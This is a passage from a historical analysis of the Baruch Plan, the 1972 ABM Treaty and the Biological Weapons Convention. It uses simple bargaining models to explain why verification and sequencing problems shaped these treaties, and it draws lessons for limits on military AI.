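Baruch spent much of the summer arguing about the veto, which was probably the least important of these differences. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both told him so. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote, so abolishing the veto would have done little to make punishment more likely. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

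### Why neither side would go first

The order of steps was a much harder problem. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what Americans did not know about its atomic research and its uranium. Baruch wanted Moscow to disclose both at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

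The earlier example of two rivals can show how large the problem was. A completed deal is worth 3 to each side and an open arms race is worth 2. Suppose one side must make a concession first, and that if the other side then walks away, the first side loses g and the other gains g. If the first side thinks the other will carry on with probability c, going first is worthwhile only when

3c + (2 − g)(1 − c) ≥ 2, that is, c ≥ g/(1 + g).

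The other side gets 3 by carrying on and 2 + g by walking away, so it has a reason to carry on only if g is no more than 1. Suppose Moscow would lose 1.5 by revealing its uranium and laboratories. It would then have to be 60 per cent sure that the Americans would carry on, even though they would do better by walking away. If Washington would lose 4 by giving up its bombs first, it would have to be 80 per cent sure that Stalin would carry on, and he would gain even more by walking away.

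Negotiators can try to solve this by dividing the concessions into small steps and taking turns. If neither side is ever more than 0.5 ahead, walking away yields only 2.5. A government can dismantle bombs a few at a time, but it can't take back a map of its uranium mines once it has handed it over. Somebody also has to decide when each side's turn is over. Under the final American proposals, this would have been the Atomic Energy Commission, where Washington could count on most of the votes. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, makes the same complaint about the Authority.

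Moscow also had reason to fear what inspectors would find. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. An international survey could have revealed targets to them. This is an unusually clear case of the transparency-security trade-off, which affected the United States too. It had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, a number so secret that Truman did not know it, and full disclosure would have shown Stalin how weak the American threat was.

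Gromyko's proposed sequence was no safer for the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, before anyone could check the Soviet laboratories already working on one. Washington also would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because its army was going home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history. In 1948 Gromyko told the Security Council that anyone could object to any treaty by citing the fear of violations (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). He was right, but a government that hid a few bombs after its rival had destroyed its own would gain far more than it could by breaking most treaties.

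### From the first refusal to the Soviet bomb

Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan outright in July 1946. In August he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

The Soviet position then softened, at least on paper. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, cabled Stalin to suggest adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved two days later. His only comment was that inspectors of ordinary disarmament should be separate from the atomic inspectors, because their work, unlike atomic control, would be temporary. The historian David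 Holloway describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and on 30 December the commission adopted a report based on his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a newspaper report from the meeting, presents the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote. But the order of steps was also still in dispute. He had asked again that morning for an early ban, while the commission's report made a ban one part of a larger control treaty.

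The vote changed little, because the report went to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, according to the chronology in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August.

Most American officials had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four, which proved about right, but secrecy rules kept advisers like them from challenging Groves effectively. A government that expected a twenty-year monopoly had little reason to improve its offer, and Stalin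 had little reason to accept a poor one because he expected to end that monopoly.

### Whether either government wanted a deal

One school of historians puts most of the blame for the plan's failure on Stalin. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and it continued throughout the talks. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Moscow made its counterproposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Holloway reads the cables similarly. Stalin followed the talks closely, but that does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. He wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that.

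Other historians stress what the Americans did. Gregg Herken describes how Baruch made the plan more hawkish, and Shane Maddock calls it an obvious propaganda ploy. Baruch's team thought it had made the best offer it safely could, and preferred keeping American dominance without a deal to accepting a weaker deal. Truman had shown real interest early in 1946 but lost it by midyear, as he came to believe that concessions would not stop Soviet expansion. Oppenheimer and the other consultants seem to have been sincere, but they no longer controlled the offer.

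Gromyko's recollection fits both accounts. Forty years later he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, which suggests that no offer would have worked. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so Stalin may have refused because he did not believe this offer. Gromyko was a diplomat and may not have known Stalin's reasons, since Stalin kept atomic policy largely to himself.

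The evidence against Stalin is stronger, since he was building a bomb while his delegates called for a ban. But the United States never made an offer that tested his intentions. Baruch's terms gave him good reasons to refuse, so he could do so without explaining why he wanted a bomb. An offer to halt American production in exchange for the first Soviet disclosures would have revealed more about his intentions, even if he had rejected it.

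Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it would have failed even if some of the causes had been absent. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved it. In their view, agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces.

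### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the plan to find lessons for governing powerful new technologies, including AI. They are most struck that within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, which had a monopoly on the bomb, had officially proposed international ownership of a whole industry. Some supporters were officials who cared mainly about national power, and they dropped the idea as soon as relations with Moscow worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that this is a single case, and that they know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

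The plan's closest parallel for Russia is a freeze, which would keep Russia behind in AI much as the early stages of Baruch's plan would have kept the Soviet Union behind in atomic weapons. Even if the leading state later destroyed its most advanced systems, it would still have the engineers who knew how to rebuild them.

But in 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed the limit, whereas it now resists limits on military AI. The Soviet Union wanted to ban a weapon it did not yet have, while Russia is already fighting with drones.

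The technology differs even more. In 1946 governments owned the atomic plants, and there were few enough for an international body to take over. Private companies in many places build most AI, and businesses already depend on it. An authority that owned every dangerous AI system would have to run a large part of the civilian economy or find a way to separate military uses from civilian ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants failed at an easier version of that separation when they relied on denaturing to make nuclear fuel unusable in weapons.

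AI also has no equivalent of uranium. The UN commission's scientists found that nobody could make nuclear fuel without uranium or thorium, so a body that controlled the mines would control every later stage of production. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but people can copy a trained model and run it elsewhere. Even uranium was harder to control than Groves believed. He claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's output, yet the Soviets found enough for a bomb.

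Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects how long a weaker state can safely wait. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little, so Stalin could make his country much safer without matching the American arsenal. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so Russia cannot count on reaching a level at which the remaining gap stops mattering.

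Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the history to superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. The agency has done useful work, but its compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The great powers accepted limits on their own arsenals only later, in separate agreements, and by then Moscow had missiles and warheads to trade.

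## How Moscow came to want the ABM Treaty

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to limit atomic weapons, which it did not yet have. Twenty years later it was also reluctant to limit missile defences, although this time it was ahead. It was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and the United States had deployed none. At a summit in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, turned down an American proposal to limit such defences. In May 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited them severely.

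### Kosygin at Glassboro

President Lyndon Johnson first asked for talks on missiles and missile defences in December 1966. Kosygin agreed in principle in February 1967, but no talks followed (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Johnson got another chance that June, when Kosygin came to the United Nations after the Six-Day War and the two met in Glassboro, New Jersey.

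Over lunch on 23 June Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, urged Kosygin to limit both offensive and defensive nuclear weapons. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and asked what mankind could gain from a deal that stopped only defences. He said he would agree if McNamara considered the two together, according to the *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. McNamara replied that he had proposed exactly this. Two days later Kosygin was still complaining that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences. He also saw little chance of progress while the war in Vietnam continued, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

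Accounts of Kosygin's mood differ. McNamara later recalled him turning red and pounding the table, the National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused", and the official summary mentions neither reaction.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, was puzzled. In an August 1967 letter held by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the Soviet government must have misunderstood the offer, and wondered whether its quarrel with China had played a part. Kieninger gives a simpler explanation, from the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Kosygin had no authority from the Politburo to bargain. The Soviet Union was also in the middle of a huge missile build-up, and its leaders did not want to negotiate until they had caught up.

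Kosygin's objection may still have been sincere. In London that February, he had said that defences save lives and do not cause arms races, which is what most people would assume.

### How a shield can add warheads

McNamara argued against missile defences because the other side would build more warheads to preserve its ability to retaliate. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of them. The victim could still hit back with 200, which is enough to deter the attack. If one side then builds 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, it can block the entire retaliation. To get 200 warheads through again, the other side needs 400 to survive the attack. Since only a fifth survive, it needs 2,000 in all, 1,000 more than it had before.

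A country that builds a missile defence may end up less safe than before. Its rival cannot know how well the interceptors work, so it has to plan as if they work perfectly and add warheads to compensate. If the interceptors then stop only 100 warheads, 300 would land in a retaliatory strike instead of 200, and 1,900 in an all-out surprise attack instead of 1,000. Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser who had spent years working on such systems, warned Johnson in January 1967 that the United States would "certainly overbuild" in response to Soviet defences, according to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967).

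A missile shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. It works much better against a retaliation already weakened by a first strike than against a full attack, so each side has a reason to fire first.

The argument depends on what the alternatives cost. The threatened state could hide its warheads better, for example in submarines. If 400 of its original 1,000 survived an attack, it would need no new ones. If warheads were very expensive, it might not respond at all. McNamara thought offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin told Johnson he was shocked by this reasoning and complained of a "commercial approach".

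American planners had already responded to the Soviet programme. In January 1965 Johnson authorised work on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which would let a single missile send warheads to several separate targets. One justification was that Soviet defences might grow.

### What changed in Moscow

On 21 June 1968 Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he was ready to exchange views on strategic arms "more concretely". The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August, and then Richard Nixon's election, delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation offered, as one option, to let each side defend only its capital. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, the Soviet delegates showed interest immediately and strongly reaffirmed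 it that August. Moscow had therefore changed its position before the hard bargaining began.

By then Moscow had nearly caught up in missiles. In 1964, when it was far behind, it had rejected an American proposal for a freeze. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 land-based launchers by mid-1968, against their own 1,054, but by 1972 it had overtaken the United States. This fits Fearon's account of why states hold out for better terms, and it explains why Moscow was willing to talk in 1969 and not in 1967, but not why it accepted such strict limits on defences, where it had the lead.

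Soviet leaders had probably also lost faith in their own interceptors. In August 1970 the CIA reported that they had significantly scaled back the Moscow system, and judged that they had likely done so because they recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it. Money was also short. At Glassboro Kosygin had told Johnson that he was about to present a three-year budget and was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful projects. A treaty that allowed defence of the capital would let the Soviet Union keep the system it was already building and save the cost of a larger one.

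Some scholars give much of the credit to scientists. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that a community of American experts worked out the theory of nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government, and then spread the idea to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how the idea reached Soviet leaders. The main channel was the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, when they had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy.

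At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Rani's 2022 case study, which tests Evangelista's argument, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American view in January but became more sympathetic later that year after further informal meetings. A smaller Soviet-American group began meeting in 1965, and Soviet officials attended one of its sessions in December 1967. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, the senior physicists Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov then helped to persuade their government.

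*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a September 1972 memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers that also credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. But Millionshchikov was prominent in Pugwash and was reporting on its achievements, so he had reason to overstate its influence.

The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced Brezhnev. Rani found very little evidence that they appealed to the leaders directly, although Soviet secrecy means such appeals could easily have gone unrecorded. Soviet officials did adopt the American argument in negotiations, but they may have done so because their counterparts used it. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders already thought missile defence was hopeless and would have signed anyway.

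Parity and the failings of the Moscow system seem to be the better-supported explanations. But a government that has lost faith in its own interceptors can stop building them without a treaty. A treaty would also restrain the Americans, whose engineers might succeed where Soviet ones had failed. The scientists and the American programme itself may have helped Soviet leaders see why restraining them mattered.

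### Did the United States have to build a shield in order to trade it?

After Glassboro, Johnson approved a thin national missile defence called Sentinel. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites, the first of which would protect missile silos in the northern plains. That August the Senate split evenly over the programme, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Safeguard's supporters called it a bargaining chip, meaning a weapon that a state builds or keeps so it can trade it away in negotiations.

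The idea has some logic, since no state will make concessions to limit a weapon its rival will never build. A State Department paper of January 1970 warned that if Safeguard looked unlikely to go ahead, the Soviet incentive to negotiate might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". Soviet delegates had already expressed concern about the system in the first round of talks.

Advocates also cited the timing. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted down an attempt to hold back Sentinel, and three days later Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss missile defences. But Kosygin had written to Johnson three days before the vote, so the vote did not influence him, though the programme may have.

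The theory explains events after April 1970 less well. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, apparently expected Moscow to refuse the capital-only option. A refusal would have helped them get Congress to approve more Safeguard sites. When the Soviet delegates welcomed the option, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, worried that the news would leak and damage Safeguard. The administration then backed away from its offer. In March 1971 it proposed four American sites to one Soviet site, which the Soviet side thought absurd. It later proposed ratios of three to one and two to one.

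That August, Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for defending the missile fields. He still wanted to defend them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because doing so would put pressure on Moscow. By then Moscow had been willing for more than a year to accept the smallest system on offer, and Washington had become the reluctant side.

It was also a poor bargaining chip. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff reported that, against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. They thought Congress was "highly unlikely" to pay for a wider shield, and Soviet diplomats could learn this from American newspapers. Before the 1969 vote, Senator George Aiken had warned that a narrow win would leave Nixon in a weak bargaining position. Time reported that Everett Dirksen,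 the Republican leader, replied that a narrow win was as good as a large one.

Safeguard may have helped the United States secure limits on Soviet offensive missiles. The Soviet Union was still adding these missiles and the United States was not. In May 1971 Kissinger got Dobrynin to agree that the two governments would negotiate limits on offensive missiles and ABMs at the same time, and a year later Moscow accepted a freeze on its launchers. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, saw little value even in this freeze. He argued that the Soviets by then wanted to test a new generation of missiles more than they wanted to deploy extra old ones, so each side had traded away something it was unlikely to build.

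Hayes objected more generally that a bargaining chip is useful in a negotiation only if it looks like a weapon its owner intends to keep. Making it look that way takes money, tests and public arguments for the weapon, which create supporters who will fight to keep it. Safeguard was easy to give up because half the Senate had never wanted it, but the United States wanted its multiple warheads and kept them.

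So a rival probably has to believe that the weapon is coming, but does not have to see it deployed. The first Safeguard site began operating only in 1975, three years after the treaty. NATO's missile deployments in Europe in the 1980s are better evidence for building first. The drones and targeting software that armies now rely on resemble the multiple warheads more than Safeguard, which makes today's military AI less likely to serve as a bargaining chip.

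### What the treaty limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

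Article XII let each side check compliance without inspectors, using national technical means, chiefly satellites. It also forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, as NTI explains. This gave legal protection to the spying both countries had been doing from space for a decade. A joint commission dealt with complaints. Satellites worked well for checking limits on missile shields because a shield needs enormous radars that take years to build in the open. Software needs no such construction, so satellites would be far less help with most limits on AI.

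The negotiators also restricted weapons that did not exist yet, such as lasers. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted the treaty to define an ABM system as well as list its parts. He told his Soviet counterpart that otherwise they might limit only "launchers, interceptors, and radars", and the treaty would not cover a new kind of defence. The American military chiefs opposed such restrictions. In August 1971 Nixon settled on a ban on developing or testing sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems, which would still allow research on fixed land-based lasers. He also told the delegates not to discuss future systems in detail, so as not to draw attention to American interest in them.

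That vagueness caused trouble in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defense in space and his administration's lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to permit more development and testing. Members of the original delegation objected, and the Clinton administration eventually restored the stricter reading. Diplomats who define an autonomous weapon face a similar choice between listing the components of today's systems, which engineers can design around, and describing a function, whose scope lawyers can dispute.

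### Why multiple warheads escaped

The treaty came with a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Together the two are often called SALT I. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

A ban on multiple-warhead missiles could be verified only if it came before testing was finished. Satellites and radars could detect flight tests, but after those ended, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or several, and Moscow would not admit inspectors. The United States ran its first test on 16 August 1968. Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium the following April, but Kissinger advised Nixon that it would limit his options. Nixon and Kissinger both hoped that better technology would restore some of the superiority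 the United States had lost in numbers.

The two sides exchanged proposals in April 1970, each favoring the side that made it. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which they had good reason to think Moscow would reject. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, an arrangement that would have let them catch up and that nobody could have verified. The United States began deploying the new missiles that June.

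Smith had warned Nixon's National Security Council a year earlier that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In June 1972 Nixon's aide Alexander Haig calculated that the United States would have about 5,900 missile warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700, and Kissinger assured senators that the lead would last as long as the agreement did. But the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. *Reflections The SALT Process* puts the increase since 1972 at about 3,000 warheads on each side.

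Missiles with multiple warheads brought back the danger that limits on defences were supposed to reduce. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With single warheads, an attacker would use up its entire force to destroy 500 silos. With three warheads on each missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

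Rani doubts that the Soviet build-up would have been much faster without the ABM Treaty, and thinks the treaty's larger benefit was to improve relations and make later agreements easier. Nixon's advisers understood that a ban on defences led logically to a ban on multiple warheads, whose main official purpose was to overwhelm defences. The treaty removed most of that purpose, but the United States was already deploying the warheads. A narrow rule on military AI could fail in the same way. If it banned only weapons that choose their own targets, armies might invest in software that picks the targets and leaves a soldier a few seconds to approve them.

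### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, which would have been legal. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

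Former Soviet officials later said the military had picked the site largely because building on the permafrost farther north would have cost much more. If so, Moscow broke the treaty for convenience and not to build a secret missile defense, though the Americans had no way of knowing this at the time. National technical means worked as intended, since the satellites found the radar before it was finished, but it then took six years and a reforming Soviet government to get an admission.

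The United States left the treaty openly, under Article XV, which let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that its "supreme interests" were in jeopardy. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, ending the treaty after thirty years. His administration regarded it as a relic of the Cold War that stood in the way of defences against countries such as North Korea and Iraq.

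Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. The Russian parliament had approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, which SALT I had not covered.

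Russian officials have cited the withdrawal ever since as proof that American commitments do not last. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. He said Russia had tried for years to talk Washington out of leaving the treaty, and that nobody had listened.

The complaint is partly self-serving. Washington left under a withdrawal clause that Moscow had agreed to, while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly violated the treaty, and some of the weapons Putin displayed came from Soviet projects that began before the withdrawal. The few dozen interceptors that the United States later built in Alaska and California could not stop a large Russian attack. But the worry about what might follow was reasonable, and in January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole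 country, which the treaty would have forbidden. An American negotiator who offered Russia a limit on military AI would have to explain why a later president could not abandon it on six months' notice.

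## The Biological Weapons Convention, signed and secretly broken

The American, British and Soviet governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention provided no inspectors, and satellites could not show whether a fermenter held vaccine or anthrax. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and violated it until the country dissolved in 1991.

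### Why nobody insisted on inspection

Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. In the late 1960s Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty on them. On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive programme whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, after which Moscow and Washington negotiated the final wording between them.

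Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had some military value. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that germs sprayed from an aircraft could spread over a very large area. But the weapons took days to work and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Germ weapons were also cheap, so a country with an expensive nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them as a substitute.

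The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The final text left complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In the earlier example of two rivals, a state gets 3 for complying and 4 for cheating unnoticed. If the weapon is worth so little that secret cheating yields less than 3, the state will comply without enforcement. American officials had concluded that their own germ weapons were worth roughly that little, and the treaty worked only if Soviet officials had reached the same conclusion.

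### Biopreparat

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes how Moscow decided to start a large new programme based on genetic engineering around the time Nixon was closing the American biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, had told the leadership that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new techniques could produce new weapons. The military then funded research that he and his colleagues wanted to do anyway.

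Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company and did make some vaccines and medicines. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, it was part of a network of nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, while the defence ministry openly ran five laboratories of its own. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularaemia for use as weapons, and bred strains that resisted antibiotics. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise.

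### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and it again blamed the meat.

Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up germ weapons, reviewed the intelligence reports and doubted them. The reports relied mostly on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

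Meselson did not get permission to investigate on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had seized hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes. His team interviewed the families of the dead and plotted where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

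According to Infection Control Today, a faulty filter let the spores out, killing people up to three miles away and animals more than 25 miles away. Counts of human deaths range from 64 in Guillemin's *Anthrax* (1999) to 68 in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994).

Even after an accident killed more than 60 people in a large city, the matter remained unsettled for thirteen years. Without the accident, foreigners would have had much less evidence, since a laboratory that contains its germs shows few outward signs of its work.

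### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Many Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The fullest account of the programme is by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed some of its former senior scientists. They argue that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

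In the late 1960s the United States ran a secret campaign to deceive Moscow about its weapons, which falsely implied that it had a hidden germ programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", though they say only that it may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief in such a programme.

Alibek's account supports the claim that people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. He later wrote that he had assumed so until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet team that toured four American sites and found no weapons work at any of them. Still, people who spent their careers on a forbidden programme have an obvious motive to say they thought the other side had one too. Ovchinnikov's lobbying is also enough to explain the programme without any fear of the Americans.

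The example of two rivals suggests when such a belief would matter. Let s be the chance, in one state's opinion, that its rival is already cheating, and p the chance that either side's cheating comes to light. Suppose that a state which complies while its rival cheats gets 1 if it fails to notice, and 2 if it notices and arms in reply. On average, complying pays

3(1 − s) + (1 + p)s,

and cheating pays

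(4 − 2p)(1 − s) + 2s.

Complying is at least as good when

s ≤ 2 − 1/p.

If p is 0.8, a state will comply even if it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If p is 0.6, it will tolerate only a 33 per cent chance, and at 0.5 any suspicion makes it cheat. Below 0.5, it gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely.

The treaty had no inspectors, so p was probably well below 0.5. If Soviet leaders valued the weapons as much as the example assumes, they would have cheated whatever they believed about the Americans. Their false belief more likely affected how large the programme was than whether it existed. Suspicion would do more damage to a treaty with moderately good inspection, and governments add to that suspicion when they exaggerate their secret weapons to impress a rival.

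### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts had removed evidence and prepared cover stories.

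Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was more forthcoming. In the spring of 1992 he banned offensive work and told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the anthrax outbreak. Russia also acknowledged the Soviet programme in a declaration to the other parties. That September the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites.

The visits began in 1993 and stopped the next year. Western teams visited civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the West, including Pfizer premises. But the governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access to Western ones, and the talks had ended by the late 1990s.

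No foreign inspector has entered the three main Russian military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and thought Russia might still have parts of an offensive programme. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies. By 2012 Russian officials were again denying the Soviet programme that Yeltsin had admitted.

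Yeltsin's candour shows that a new leader can reverse a policy of concealment, as the research on domestic politics and arms control would predict. But he could not, or did not, make the military open its facilities. A negotiator who waits for a more cooperative government in Moscow might face the same problem, because the generals and their laboratories would still be there.

### The verification protocol of 2001

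After the Soviet revelations, the convention's parties tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify but would put security and commercial secrets at risk. Both complaints can be true. In terms of the example, p was too low and k was too high, which is the transparency-security trade-off at its worst. American drug companies did not want foreign inspectors in their plants, and the government had secrets of its own. That September The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been secretly building a germ bomb and a small germ factory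 for research on defences. Officials said this was legal, but foreign inspectors might well have disagreed.

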